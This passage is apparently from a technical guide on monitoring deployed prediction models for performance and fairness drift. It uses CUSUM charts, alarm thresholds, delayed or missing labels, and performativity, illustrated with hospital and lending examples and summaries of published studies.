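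The formula also stops making sense when delay is extremely harmful. If an extra miss did \$2 million of harm, the best ARL would be 51 cases, or half a day, which is less than the CUSUM needs to detect the fall. No threshold would then work well, and a clinician should probably check every case.

### From the ARL to a threshold

For the hospital's CUSUM, a threshold of about 4.7 gives an ARL of 5,140 cases. The logarithm rule would give a much higher threshold of 8.5. With the sum e-detector, the hospital can set the threshold at 5,140 without further calculation and get an actual ARL of about 6,000.

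Simulation can be used to set the threshold for almost any monitor. The hospital draws cases at random, with replacement, from a period when the model was working well, and feeds them to the monitor until it raises an alarm. The average length of many runs estimates the ARL, and the hospital adjusts the threshold until this average matches the target. The standard deviation of the run lengths is about equal to their mean, so 1,000 runs give the ARL to within about 6%.

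The threshold is quicker to set if the target is a probability of false alarm (PFA) over a fixed period. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, simulated 500 periods without a change and recorded the chart's highest value in each. The 90th percentile of those values is the threshold for a PFA of 10%.

The hospital should then replay its past data in their original order, as it would to check an e-detector. Two years of records should produce about 14 false alarms at an ARL of 5,140, and anything from 7 to 22 would be consistent with that. Forty alarms would mean the simulation left something out or the model had a real problem nobody noticed. An ARL of 73,000 is much harder to check, because the same two years should produce only about one false alarm, and none or three would prove little.

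### Economic design and reviewers' time

Factory engineers have made this kind of calculation since 1956, when A. J. Duncan published a cost model for Shewhart charts. A factory has more to decide than the hospital, because measuring items costs money. Goel, Jain and Wu (1968), in *An Algorithm for the Determination of the Economic Design of X-Charts*, used Duncan's model to find the sample size, control-limit width and time between samples that minimise cost. They also showed how sensitive the minimum cost was to these choices.

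Later models include more kinds of cost. *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (2017) counts production costs before and after the change, false alarms, the search for a cause, repairs and sampling. It also separates processes that keep running during repairs from those that stop, which would matter a great deal to the hospital. If every alarm took the model out of service for a day, and clinicians working without it missed ten more patients than usual, a false alarm would cost \$205,000 and the best ARL would rise to about 211,000 cases, or nearly six years. The hospital could use two thresholds on the same CUSUM, having an analyst investigate at 4.7 and switching the model off at about 8.4.

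Standard cost formulas may not suit a CUSUM. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) builds on Lorenzen and Vance's 1986 cost model, which it describes as the most widely used of its type. *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* calls the Lorenzen–Vance formula a fallacy for memory-type charts, which carry evidence from one sample to the next, as a CUSUM does. Simulating the total cost at several thresholds avoids the need for the formula.

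Many organisations base the threshold on the number of alarms their reviewers can handle rather than on costs. If the hospital's analyst has time for two false alarms a year, the ARL has to be at least 18,250 cases. The delay is then about 44 cases longer than at the cheapest ARL. The cost formula can still be used to value the analyst's time. Allowing a third false alarm each year would add \$5,000 of work but shorten the delay by about 14 cases, which is worth \$14,000 a year.

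### When the baseline is only an estimate

A threshold of 4.7 gives the intended ARL only if the true positive rate is exactly 80% when nothing is wrong. Suppose the hospital estimated that rate from 1,000 past cases, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The ARL is about 2,700 cases if the actual rate is 79%, and about 11,000 if it is 81%. There is about a one-in-five chance that the actual rate is at least a point below the estimate, which would make false alarms at least roughly twice as frequent as planned.

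Jones, Champ and Rigdon (2001), in *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated*, found that estimating the parameters of an EWMA chart can make false alarms substantially more frequent and the chart less sensitive to real changes. Their 2004 paper, *The Run Length Distribution of the CUSUM Chart with Estimated Parameters*, provides a way to approximate how long such a CUSUM chart runs before an alarm.

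Gandy and Kvaløy simulated a CUSUM for normally distributed data with an intended average run length (ARL) of 100. When they estimated the baseline from 50 past observations, the real ARL was below 50 more than 20% of the time. Even with 1,000 past observations, the ARL still varied substantially from one estimated baseline to another.

Gandy and Kvaløy show that short ARLs become more common if the hospital chooses a threshold that makes the ARL correct on average over all the baselines it could have estimated. Some baseline errors produce extremely long ARLs, which pull up the average, so the correction makes the chart more sensitive when most operators need a less sensitive one.

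They propose choosing a threshold that gives at least the intended ARL with 90% probability. The hospital would draw a new sample of 1,000 cases, with replacement, from its 1,000 baseline cases, and estimate the true positive rate from it. It would then calculate two thresholds for a chart that uses this new estimate. The first gives the intended ARL if the new estimate is right, and the second gives it if cases come from the original 1,000. The difference between the two thresholds is the error from trusting the new sample. After repeating this many times, the hospital would raise its own threshold by enough to cover the error in 90% of the repetitions.

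In the simulations, this adjustment met its 90% target and lengthened the delay only slightly. It also worked on skewed data when Gandy and Kvaløy resampled the observations directly, especially when they had 500 observations, but failed when they resampled from a fitted normal distribution. The method extends to risk-adjusted charts if the operator resamples whole patient records. In a test on survival times, the PFA stayed within the intended 10% about 90% of the time with the adjustment, but only about 60% of the time without it.

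For the hospital, protection at the 90% level would raise the threshold from 4.7 to about 6.1 and add about 50 cases to the delay. With 10,000 baseline cases, the added delay would be only about 13 cases. A longer baseline is therefore worth collecting, provided the model was working properly throughout.

### Clusters and seasons

Clusters of misses also shorten the ARL, much as the duplicated patient records did. Suppose the chance of a miss is 36% after a miss and 16% after a hit. The overall miss rate is still 20%, but the CUSUM's ARL drops to roughly a quarter of the intended figure, because a few clusters can push the total over the threshold.

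A simulation that draws one case at a time breaks up the clusters, so it will not reveal this. The hospital should instead draw whole days or weeks of cases, with each block much longer than a typical cluster. It could also make the expected chance of a miss depend on the previous cases, as a risk-adjusted chart does with a patient's condition. Gandy and Kvaløy's theory covers independent observations, and they only conjecture that their adjustment would work for autocorrelated data.

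Seasonal changes distort the ARL more slowly. Suppose the true positive rate is 78% in the winter half-year, when respiratory infections make patients harder to classify, and 82% in the summer half-year, so the average is still 80%. The CUSUM with a threshold of 4.7 would raise about 12 false alarms each winter and fewer than one each summer, compared with the seven a year the hospital planned for. In summer it would also be slow to detect a real fall, because the rate would start two points above the baseline.

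The best remedy is a baseline that changes with the season, but estimating one well takes several years of data. A hospital with only one year of data can at least compare each month with the same month a year earlier. Re-estimating the baseline every month would also remove the seasonal pattern, but it would hide a gradual decline in the model.

### A threshold that did not transfer

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a fairness monitor whose threshold depended on a short baseline. They used synthetic patient records for 16 diseases and generated three cohorts with different random seeds, for 48 runs in all.

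The monitor compared patients who had commercial insurance with patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. For each window of 1,200 patients, it computed the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate between the two groups and kept the larger gap. A CUSUM added up how far the larger gap exceeded its baseline mean plus an allowance of 0.005. The baseline came from the first eight windows, and the alarm threshold was a multiple of the standard deviation in those windows, with a minimum of 0.15. At window 20 of 40, Roy and colleagues began lowering the model's scores for the uninsured and Medicaid patients, so that it missed more of their true cases.

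| Threshold in standard deviations | Changes detected | Mean delay when detected | False alarms | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.46 windows | 59 | 10 windows |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.50 windows | 27 | 21 windows |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.87 windows | 11 | 52 windows |

The highest threshold cut false alarms by more than 80% and lost only three detections, but the mean delay roughly doubled, from about 1,800 patients to 3,400. The mean also understates the delay because it leaves out the changes that the monitor never detected.

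The averages hide large differences between cohorts. At six standard deviations, all 27 false alarms came from five runs in one cohort, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The ARL of 21 windows therefore describes hardly any individual run. Each run had 12 monitored windows before the change, so those five runs had a false alarm about every two windows, while the other 43 had none.

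Roy and colleagues trace part of the problem to the threshold rule. The cohort with the missed changes had the noisiest baseline, so the rule gave it the highest thresholds, even though noise already made its changes hard to detect. In the cohort with the false alarms, the baseline mean was lower and varied more between diseases.

Eight baseline windows are also too few for an allowance as small as 0.005. With a standard deviation of about 0.05 per window, the standard error of the baseline mean is about 0.018, even if the windows are independent. If the estimate is one standard error too low, the CUSUM climbs by about 0.013 per window even when the metric hasn't changed, and reaches the average threshold of 0.31 after about 24 windows. Raising the threshold only delays the false alarm.

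The three synthetic cohorts show why a hospital should not copy another hospital's threshold, even for the same model, though they cannot show how often the problem occurs in real hospitals. Roy and colleagues recommend no default threshold. They advise operators to choose the average run length first, then set the threshold with data from the population the model serves, and repeat the process when that population changes.

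### Thresholds set by convention

Commercial tools usually don't take the ARL into account. AWS's SageMaker Clarify, for example, checks a deployed model for bias at regular intervals. In the example in *Bias drift for models in production*, the user allows a selection-rate gap between −0.1 and 0.1, and Clarify computes the gap every two days from the data in that window. Because a small window can show a large gap by chance, Clarify also computes a confidence interval and raises an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the allowed range.

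The interval prevents many false alarms, but Clarify judges each window separately, so it can be slow to detect a real gap. Suppose each window has 200 people from each group and the model selects about 40% of them. A 95% interval then extends about 9.6 points either side of the estimate, so the measured gap has to exceed 19.6 points to cause an alert. If the true gap is 12 points, which is over the 10-point limit, the chance of an alert is about 6% per window and the average wait is 33 days. If the true gap is 20 points, the chance is about 53% and the average wait is about four days. These chances and waits depend on how many people happen to be in each window, and the user doesn't set them directly.

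AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, though existing customers can still use it, according to its *Clarify availability change* notice. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* offers open-source examples as replacements for a related product, and these also come with fixed thresholds. One sends an alert when accuracy falls below 0.80, another when more than 30% of the input features have drifted, and a third when more than 5% have. The user has to set the fairness thresholds. Defaults like these are reasonable placeholders, but an accuracy limit of 0.80 would immediately raise an alarm for a model that normally scores 0.78, and would raise none if accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.81.

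*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes FAPE, a fairness-auditing framework that combines a conventional limit with a CUSUM. Its monitor adds up the amount by which the selection-rate gap exceeds 0.11, which is the common 0.1 limit plus a small allowance, and raises an alarm when the total passes 0.1. A steady gap of 0.15 therefore causes an alarm at the third check and a steady gap of 0.12 at about the eleventh, while a steady gap of 0.105 never does. Unlike Clarify, FAPE can accumulate evidence of a small excess over many windows.

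Narla tested the monitor on 21 combinations of model and dataset, after adjusting each model's decision thresholds to reduce its gap. A simulated shift then undid 60% of that adjustment. The monitor flagged nine models within two steps of deployment, because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below 0.1. Seven or eight steps into the shift, it flagged five more. It never flagged the other seven. One of these reached a gap of about 0.13, but the test ended before the total passed 0.1.

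The size of the shift was a fixed share of each model's adjustment, so the results show how the monitor responds to those particular gaps, but not its ARL, which depends heavily on sample size. If a model selected about 40% of people and had a true gap of 0.08, which is within the limit, the monitor would raise a false alarm about once every 20 windows with 100 people from each of two groups per window, but almost never with 1,000 from each.

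An operator can keep the 0.1 limit as the tolerance, since that is a decision about how much unfairness to accept. The alarm threshold on the running total is also 0.1, but that value has no such justification. The operator should replace it with a value from simulations that use the real window sizes and a true gap equal to the tolerance.

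## When true outcomes arrive late or never

So far, the example has assumed that the hospital learns each patient's true need on the day of the prediction. Outcomes usually take longer. A patient whom the model missed may return two weeks later, and a lender waits a year to learn whether a borrower repays a one-year loan. This label delay can be the same for every case, vary at random or depend on the outcome. Any delay in labels delays detection, but one that depends on the outcome can also bias the metric.

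### A fixed delay

Suppose the hospital confirms every patient's need 30 days after the prediction. By the first-order rule, its CUSUM needs 4 days of cases to detect a fall in the true positive rate from 80% to 70%, so the alarm comes 34 days after the fall. By then the model has missed about 340 more patients than it would have at the 80% rate.

Lowering the threshold shortens the delay only slightly. By the more exact figures, accepting a false alarm every ten days instead of every two years would cut the total delay from 32.3 days to 30.9. Faster labels would help much more. Confirming needs after 20 days instead of 30 would save \$2 million every time the model fails, since the hospital puts the cost of each day of delay at \$200,000.

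A chart that covers only a recent window may contain no labelled cases. The hospital's dashboard, for example, would have no labels if it used only predictions from the past 30 days. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, show that a window has to grow by the length of the delay to keep the same chance of containing a labelled case from a rare class.

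Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, simulated delays of a week, a month and a year. They built a simulator from a survey of mental health in the technology industry and trained a classifier to predict which workers had sought treatment. They then gradually weakened the link between treatment and how much a person's mental health interfered with work, as if more people were trying to cope alone. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, fell from 78% to about 69%.

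The monitor raised an alarm when precision in a batch of 500 predictions was more than 5 points below its starting value. With immediate labels, the first alarm came at step 6 of the 20-step change. With a week's delay it came at step 10, and with a delay of a month or a year there was no alarm. This is partly because the simulation covered only about five weeks. A month's delay would have moved the first alarm to step 24, after the simulation ended.

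The alarm was also unsteady, switching off for the three batches after step 6 even with immediate labels. Each batch had roughly 250 positive predictions, so the difference between two batches had a standard error of about 3.6 points, not much less than the 5-point limit. A CUSUM would have accumulated evidence across batches.

### Random delays and the order of cases

Now suppose the hospital's delay is random, with a mean of 30 days, and doesn't depend on the patient or the prediction. Some labels arrive within days, and the hospital can use them without waiting for the rest. How much these early labels help depends on the order in which the hospital adds cases to the chart.

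The simplest method is to add each label to the CUSUM when it arrives. But just after the model gets worse, most new labels belong to patients from before the change, which dilutes the extra misses. If the delays are exponentially distributed, the CUSUM's total does not begin to climb until about 19 days after the change.

The hospital can instead sort patients by prediction date and recompute the sums as late labels come in. This keeps results from after the change together, even when there are few of them. A more cautious method also sorts by prediction date but leaves out each day's patients until 95% of them have labels. The table gives the first-order delay in detecting a fall to 70%.

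| Label delay | By arrival date | By prediction date | After 95% of labels arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| Exactly 30 days | 34 days | 34 days | 34 days |
| Random, mean of 30 days | 36 days | 17 days | 94 days |

Sorting by prediction date takes more memory. A late label changes every sum that starts on or before that patient's prediction date, so the hospital has to keep a separate sum for each possible starting date. An e-detector keeps its ARL guarantee in this order as long as an early label is no more likely to be a miss than a late one.

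### Delays that depend on the outcome

Lenders rarely meet that condition. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 one-year loans each month. In each monthly group, 50 borrowers default at an even rate over the year, and the rest repay at the end. Six months after a group's loans begin, the lender knows of 25 defaults and no repayments. Counting only loans with a known result gives a default rate of 100%, while treating every open loan as good gives 2.5%, half the true rate of 5%.

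Counting results by arrival date works while lending is steady, since each month brings 50 defaults and 950 repayments. It fails when the lender doubles its lending, because the extra defaults arrive before the extra repayments. Just before the first of the extra loans falls due, a month brings 100 defaults and 950 repayments. The default rate appears to have risen from 5% to 9.5%, although borrowers are no more likely to default than before.

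The true positive rate is less vulnerable because it includes only patients who need care. If the delay depends only on whether a patient needs care, labels for hits and misses arrive equally fast, so the rate is out of date but not biased. Prati and de Faria simulated a delay of about 60 steps for positive cases and 5 for negative ones. Over 200 runs, the true positive rate calculated from the labels received so far was only 0.3 points too low on average.

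In a single run of another simulation, they found a rate of 86% when the true rate was 71%. They attribute the difference to an excess of early labels from one class. Chance seems at least as likely, since each figure effectively rested on about 20 positive cases.

The estimated true positive rate is biased upward if the hospital learns about hits sooner than misses. For example, it may examine flagged patients within 5 days but discover missed ones only when they return after 30 days. Among predictions made in the past 60 days, it knows the hits from the first 55 days but the misses from only the first 30, so a true positive rate of 80% appears to be 88%.

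If the delay also differs between groups, it can create an apparent fairness gap or hide a real one. Suppose missed patients in group $b$ take 50 days to return, perhaps because they live further away. The group's true positive rate would appear to be 96%. The model treats both groups equally, but the chart shows an 8-point gap in favour of group $b$, whose misses take longer to discover.

Waiting for whole cohorts to mature removes this bias. The hospital would leave out every prediction less than 50 days old, including those that already have labels, and apply the same cut-off to both groups. This would delay detection by at least 50 days.

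*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes a faster method that estimates the final total from early reports. If card holders normally report 40% of frauds in the first week, 60 first-week reports imply a total of 150. The method depends on a stable reporting pattern. If a new app raises the first-week share to 60%, the same 60 reports mean a real total of 100, and the estimate of 150 is 50% too high. For fairness monitoring, the share reported by each week would have to be measured separately for each group.

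### Charts that use partial follow-up

The lender can also compare the defaults so far with the number expected by now. After six months, 1,000 normal loans should have produced 25 defaults, so the 25 that have occurred are no cause for alarm. Time-to-event charts make this comparison, and medical statisticians developed several of them for surgery.

Older surgical charts waited for each patient's follow-up to end. As *The STRAND Chart* (Grigg, 2018) explains, the CUSUM of Steiner and colleagues is updated only after a fixed period, such as 30 days from the operation. Biswas and Kalbfleisch (2008), in *A risk-adjusted CUSUM in continuous time based on the Cox model*, introduced a version that changes continuously:

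$$G(t) = \max_{0 \le s \le t}\big\{\theta N(s,t) - (e^\theta - 1)\Lambda(s,t)\big\}.$$

Here $N(s,t)$ is the number of deaths between times $s$ and $t$. The expected number, $\Lambda(s,t)$, depends on each patient's risk and how long they were under observation in that interval. The chart is designed to detect a rise in the death rate by a factor of $e^\theta$. For a doubling, each death adds 0.69 to the total, which falls by 1 for every expected death. A patient who is alive ten days after surgery has therefore already lowered the total over those ten days.

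The hospital could use such a chart to count missed patients as they return. If 100 patients a day need care, it expects 20 misses a day at a true positive rate of 80% and 30 at 70%. Suppose missed patients return at an even rate over 30 days, and the threshold is still 11.2. By a first-order calculation, the chart detects the fall from 80% to 70% after about 27 days, compared with 35 if the hospital waits the full 30 days before counting each miss.

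The chart could detect the change even faster if it separated patients by prediction date. Biswas and Kalbfleisch's formula compares periods of time, so misses from before the change still dilute the evidence. In *CGR-CUSUM*, Gomon, Nelissen and colleagues (2022) instead look for the first patient affected by the change and count only that patient and later ones. In the hospital, this would cut the delay to about 18 days, given the right rise in the miss rate.

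Gomon and colleagues also estimate the size of the rise from the data, whereas Biswas and Kalbfleisch fix it in advance. Estimating it helps when the operator would have guessed badly, but the estimate takes time to settle, so a chart designed for the right size may detect the rise sooner. Biswas and Kalbfleisch ignore events more than a year after the operation, while Gomon and colleagues use all available follow-up. The R package *success*, described in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023), lets users compare continuous-time charts with older ones on their own data.

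Some evidence suggests that exact times are worth recording. *Risk-adjusted monitoring of survival times* (Sego, Reynolds and Woodall, 2009) used data from heart operations to compare a chart of survival times with a chart of yes-or-no outcomes. The survival-time chart was more efficient at detecting a sudden decrease in the odds of death, especially when follow-up was complete for most patients. However, another event can prevent the outcome of interest from occurring. For example, a patient may die before an artificial hip fails, so *Risk-adjusted CUSUM control charts for shared frailty survival models* (Begun, Kulinskaya and MacGregor, 2019) models death and hip failure together.

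The main drawback for fairness is that a chart of returning patients counts misses rather than measuring the true positive rate. Suppose the share of group $b$ who need care falls from 30% to 20%, while the model's miss rate among those patients rises from 20% to 30%. Misses stay at 6 per 100 patients, and the chart shows no change.

### Estimating performance from the model's confidence

If no outcomes are available yet, the model's own scores can stand in for them. Confidence-based performance estimation assumes that the scores are calibrated, so it can treat them as probabilities. Let $S_i$ be patient $i$'s score and $D_i$ be 1 if the model flags the patient and 0 otherwise. The estimated true positive rate is then

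$$\widehat{\text{TPR}} = \frac{\sum_i S_i D_i}{\sum_i S_i}.$$

For example, suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. The flagged patients' scores add up to 80, and the other 900 patients' scores add up to 20. The estimate is 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%. The hospital can calculate it on the same day and for each group separately.

The estimate fails when calibration drifts. If a new illness causes 14 more of the unflagged patients to need care but leaves their scores unchanged, the actual true positive rate drops to 80 out of 114, or 70%, while the estimate stays at 80%. Suppose all 14 are in group $b$, where the model normally catches 8 of the 10 patients who need care. The group's true positive rate falls to 8 out of 24, or 33%, but the estimated gap between groups stays at zero. *Evidence Sufficiency* warns that these estimates typically overstate performance after such a change.

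A model can also be badly calibrated from the start. On a stream of airline flights, Prati and de Faria found that a model had an average confidence of 73% but was right only 64% of the time. Using its raw confidence in place of labels that had not arrived gave an accuracy estimate 9 points higher than the estimate from known labels alone. Recalibrating the confidence as labels arrived reduced the difference to less than 2 points.

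The method counts each case awaiting a label by its calibrated probability of being positive, then replaces that value when the label arrives. In a simulation with short delays, this reduced the standard deviation of the estimated true positive rate from 5.2 to 3.7 points. But when positive labels took longer to arrive, it turned an almost unbiased estimate into one that was 5.5 points too high. The pending cases were then more often positive than their probabilities implied, so the method undercounted positive cases, especially those the model had missed. If the delay is longer than the chart's window, the estimate is based entirely on the model's own probabilities.

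### Predicting the model's errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each case. They expected this to be easier than predicting the outcome, because a model that works well overall may fail mainly on a few recognisable kinds of case. The second model only has to usually tell large errors from small ones, so the sizes it predicts can be inaccurate.

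The method first uses labelled data to choose two cut-offs. One defines a large error, and the other is the predicted error above which the monitor selects a case. The method searches for a pair that lets the monitor select as many large errors as possible while keeping small errors below 20% of the cases selected. In use, the monitor tracks the share of new cases it selects.

Suppose a detector selects cases predicted to have large errors, and it selected 10% of the labelled cases: 8% with large errors and 2% with small ones. If it later selects 15% of live cases, subtracting the 2% gives a lower bound of 13% on the share with large errors, up from 8%. To control false alarms, the detector also allows for sampling error with the kind of time-uniform bound that Podkopaev and Ramdas use for labelled data.

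The subtraction is valid only if wrong selections do not become more common:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\mathbb{P}_k(\text{selected, small error}) \le \mathbb{P}_0(\text{selected, small error}) \quad \text{for all } t,$$

where $\mathbb{P}_0$ refers to the original data and $\mathbb{P}_k$ to the $k$-th live case. If the extra 5% of selected cases in the example all had small errors, the alarm would be false. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that the condition always holds exactly. In tests on four datasets, small errors almost always made up less than 25% of the cases selected after a shift, but the share sometimes reached 40%.

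In thousands of artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Monitoring the average predicted error detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. The second models predicted error poorly in absolute terms, explaining only 10% to 26% of its variation, which supports the decision to rely on their ranking.

Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained an income classifier for each US state on 2014 census data, then applied it to other states and later years. Their method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Monitoring the average predicted error detected 1% of harmful shifts. They counted any increase in error as harmful, however small, so some of the missed shifts may not have mattered, but the absence of an alarm is still weak evidence that a model is working well.

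The assumption limits false alarms but does not ensure detection. Since the predicted error depends only on the inputs, it does not change when the same inputs begin to lead to different outcomes. The method also combines false positives and misses across all groups, so a fall in errors for group $a$ could offset a rise for group $b$. Running it separately for each group would help with this offsetting, but the condition on wrong selections would have to hold within each group, and a small group may have too few labelled cases to train or check the second model.

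### Charts of inputs and other indirect signs

Charts of the inputs can also miss a decline in performance, and they tend to raise more needless alarms. In the mental-health simulation, Lafrance and colleagues left the distribution of every input unchanged, but a common measure of distance between distributions exceeded its limit for at least one of the 22 inputs in 14 of the 21 batches, including two of the first five. A monitor that looked for unusual combinations of inputs never raised an alarm, even though precision was falling.

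*Evidence Sufficiency* reports similar results for a monitor that combined shifts in inputs, scores and uncertainty. In tests on about 590,000 card transactions, it detected every simulated change that affected the inputs, but missed changes in fraud that left the inputs unchanged. Fraudsters have a reason to cause such changes, since they try to make their transactions look ordinary.

Other signs include complaints, the rate at which staff override the model, and disagreement with a second model. Complaints and overrides can reveal changes that don't show up in the model's inputs, but they may take days or weeks to appear, and a new policy or staff shortage can also affect them. A second model will not help if the change affects both models in the same way. Complaints are especially unreliable for comparing groups, because a group that complains less may have less time or less trust in the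 hospital.

The selection-rate gap can also be computed without outcomes, but it is only an indirect sign for a hospital that wants equal true positive rates. It can widen under label shift, as in the earlier example, and it can stay the same while the model starts flagging the wrong patients.

### Buying prompt labels

The hospital could also pay clinicians to assess a random sample of patients on the day of the prediction. Prati and de Faria point out that the labelled cases represent the whole stream if the sampling does not depend on the patient or the prediction. The sample must therefore include patients the model did not flag, because they include the cases it missed. Unlike the other substitutes, this sample can reveal a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

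Sampling leaves fewer cases to monitor. If 30% of patients need care, the hospital sees about 333 patients a day. A 10% sample covers 33 of them, of whom about 10 need care. The CUSUM needs 398 such cases, so it would take 40 days to detect a fall to 70%, compared with 34 days using ordinary labels. A 25% sample would take 16 days. If ordinary labels took a year, even the 10% sample would raise the alarm almost 11 months earlier than they would.

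How the hospital divides the sample matters more for a small group. If group $b$ makes up a tenth of patients, the 10% sample includes only one patient a day from that group who needs care, and detecting a fall in the group's true positive rate would take more than a year. The hospital could instead use all 33 daily assessments for group $b$ and rely on ordinary labels for group $a$. It would then detect the fall in group $b$ in about 40 days, compared with 70 if it waited for that group's ordinary labels.

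Clinicians' first-day assessments may differ from what the hospital learns 30 days later. If clinicians recognise only the obvious cases, which the model also tends to catch, the true positive rate will look too high. The hospital should therefore give the first-day labels their own baseline and compare them with the final outcomes in each group when those arrive.

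## When the model's decisions change the outcomes it is judged by

Some outcomes are never observed, unlike late labels, which eventually arrive. A lender cannot learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, a problem statisticians call selective labels. When a doctor acts on a warning and prevents an illness, the patient stays well and the warning looks wrong in the records. This is an example of performativity, which means that a model's predictions change the outcomes they predict.

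### Outcomes the lender never sees

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and the lender's model accepts 600 of them.

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 570 | 30 |
| Rejected | 190 | 210 |

The lender sees only the top row. It knows that 5% of its borrowers default, but not that it accepts only 75% of the people who would repay. If it calculates this true positive rate from its own repayment records, it will always get 100%, however many good applicants the model turns away, because the records contain only people it accepted.

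Now suppose the model gets worse and rejects a fifth of the repayers and a fifth of the defaulters it used to accept. The true positive rate falls to 60%, but the default rate among borrowers is still 5%. The lender will notice that it makes fewer loans, but a weaker pool of applicants could have the same effect.

If groups $a$ and $b$ each supply half the applicants and all the new rejections are in group $b$, group $b$'s true positive rate drops from 75% to 45%, while both groups' default rates stay at 5%. The selection-rate gap widens from zero to 24 points. The lender can see the gap widen but cannot tell whether the model has become unfair or group $b$'s applicants have become riskier.

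The records can also make the model appear to have got worse when it hasn't. If the lender relaxes its cut-off and accepts 100 more people, of whom 15 default, its default rate rises from 5% to 6.4%. A CUSUM may then raise an alarm, although the model ranks applicants exactly as before.

Retraining on accepted applicants can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would repay, but the model accepts only the 10% who have a certain feature. All of those borrowers repay, so retraining gives the feature the maximum allowed weight. If the model were retrained on everyone's outcomes, the best weight would be zero and it would accept all applicants.

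Lenders have long tried to use the behaviour of accepted applicants to infer how rejected applicants would have behaved. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), a 2004 test by Crook and Banasik found that the assumption behind this inference holds only under narrow conditions.

A more cautious approach is to put limits on the unknown outcomes. If the lender is confident that 40% to 60% of rejected applicants would repay, the model's true positive rate was between 70% and 78% before the decline and is between 59% and 69% after it. These ranges do not overlap, so the rate must have fallen. Without that estimate, the ranges are 59% to 100% and 47% to 100%, which overlap, so the lender cannot tell whether the rate fell. Valdrighi and colleagues use similar limits for retraining, assuming the worst case for rejected applicants. In their lending simulation, this worked almost as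 well as having every label.

### Warnings that prevent the event

Suppose a model flags patients who may develop septic shock. Without extra treatment, 100 of 1,000 patients would develop it. The model flags 80 of those 100 and 20 other patients. Doctors treat every flagged patient, which prevents 60 of the 80 cases.

| | Septic shock | No septic shock |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 20 (80 without treatment) | 80 (20 without treatment) |
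| No warning | 20 | 880 |

From the recorded outcomes, the true positive rate appears to be 50% instead of 80%, and precision appears to be 20% instead of 80%. Sixty correct warnings look like false positives because doctors acted on them.

If this error were constant, it would only shift the monitor's baseline, but it changes with doctors' behaviour. If at first they treat only half of the patients with warnings, the recorded true positive rate is 71%. As they come to trust the model and treat all of them, the rate falls to 50%, and the monitor raises an alarm even though the model is preventing more illness than before.

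If doctors lose trust in a model, their response can hide a real decline in its performance. Suppose the model's actual true positive rate drops from 80% to 60%, and doctors respond by treating only 40% of the patients with warnings. Then 42 patients with warnings and 40 without develop septic shock. The recorded true positive rate is 42/82, or 51%, slightly higher than before the decline.

Unequal treatment also distorts comparisons between groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients like these, and doctors treat every patient who gets a warning in group $a$ but only half of those who get one in group $b$. The recorded true positive rate is 50% in group $a$ and 71% in group $b$, so the model appears to work better for group $b$, even though 30 more people in that group developed septic shock.

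### Monitoring the patients whom doctors did not treat

*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) starts from the simple remedy of leaving out treated patients. Suppose doctors treat a random half of the patients with warnings. Of the 50 they leave untreated, 40 develop septic shock, as do 20 patients without warnings. The true positive rate among untreated patients is therefore 40 out of 60, or 67%, which is still wrong. But precision is 40 out of 50, or 80%, which is right. Leaving out treated patients removes many high-risk patients from the data, but the remaining patients with warnings still show how often a warning is correct.

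Feng and colleagues therefore monitor conditional performance, meaning how often the event occurs among patients with the same prediction. For a model that predicts risks, this is calibration among untreated patients, which should not depend on how many similar patients the doctors treated. A model can pass this test and still be useless, for example if it gives every patient the same average risk.

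The method needs one of two assumptions about how doctors choose whom to treat. Let $Y_t(0)$ be the outcome that patient $t$ would have without extra treatment, $A_t$ the treatment decision (1 for treatment, 0 for none), $\hat f_t(X_t)$ the predicted risk and $\mathcal{F}_t$ everything recorded before that patient. Conditional exchangeability means that

$$Y_t(0) \perp A_t \mid \hat f_t(X_t), \mathcal{F}_t.$$

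The assumption is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, doctors' treatment choices are unrelated to who would have become ill without treatment. It fails if doctors notice signs of illness that the model does not use. Suppose 100 patients have a predicted risk of 30%, and 30 of them would become ill without treatment. If doctors treat the 20 who look sickest, including 12 of those 30, only 18 of the 80 untreated patients become ill, or 22.5%.

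The second assumption, time-constant selection bias, allows such a difference as long as it stays the same. For each predicted risk $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_t(0) \mid \hat f_t(X_t){=}q, \mathcal{F}_t] - \mathbb{E}[Y_t \mid \hat f_t(X_t){=}q, A_t{=}0, \mathcal{F}_t] = h(q) \quad \text{for all } t.$$

In the example, $h$ is 7.5 points. If the real risk rises from 30% to 40%, the rate among untreated patients rises from 22.5% to 32.5%, so the monitor measures the change correctly even though both rates are too low. But if the real risk stays at 30% and doctors start treating 20 patients at random instead of picking out the sickest, the untreated rate rises from 22.5% to 30% with no change in the model or the patients.

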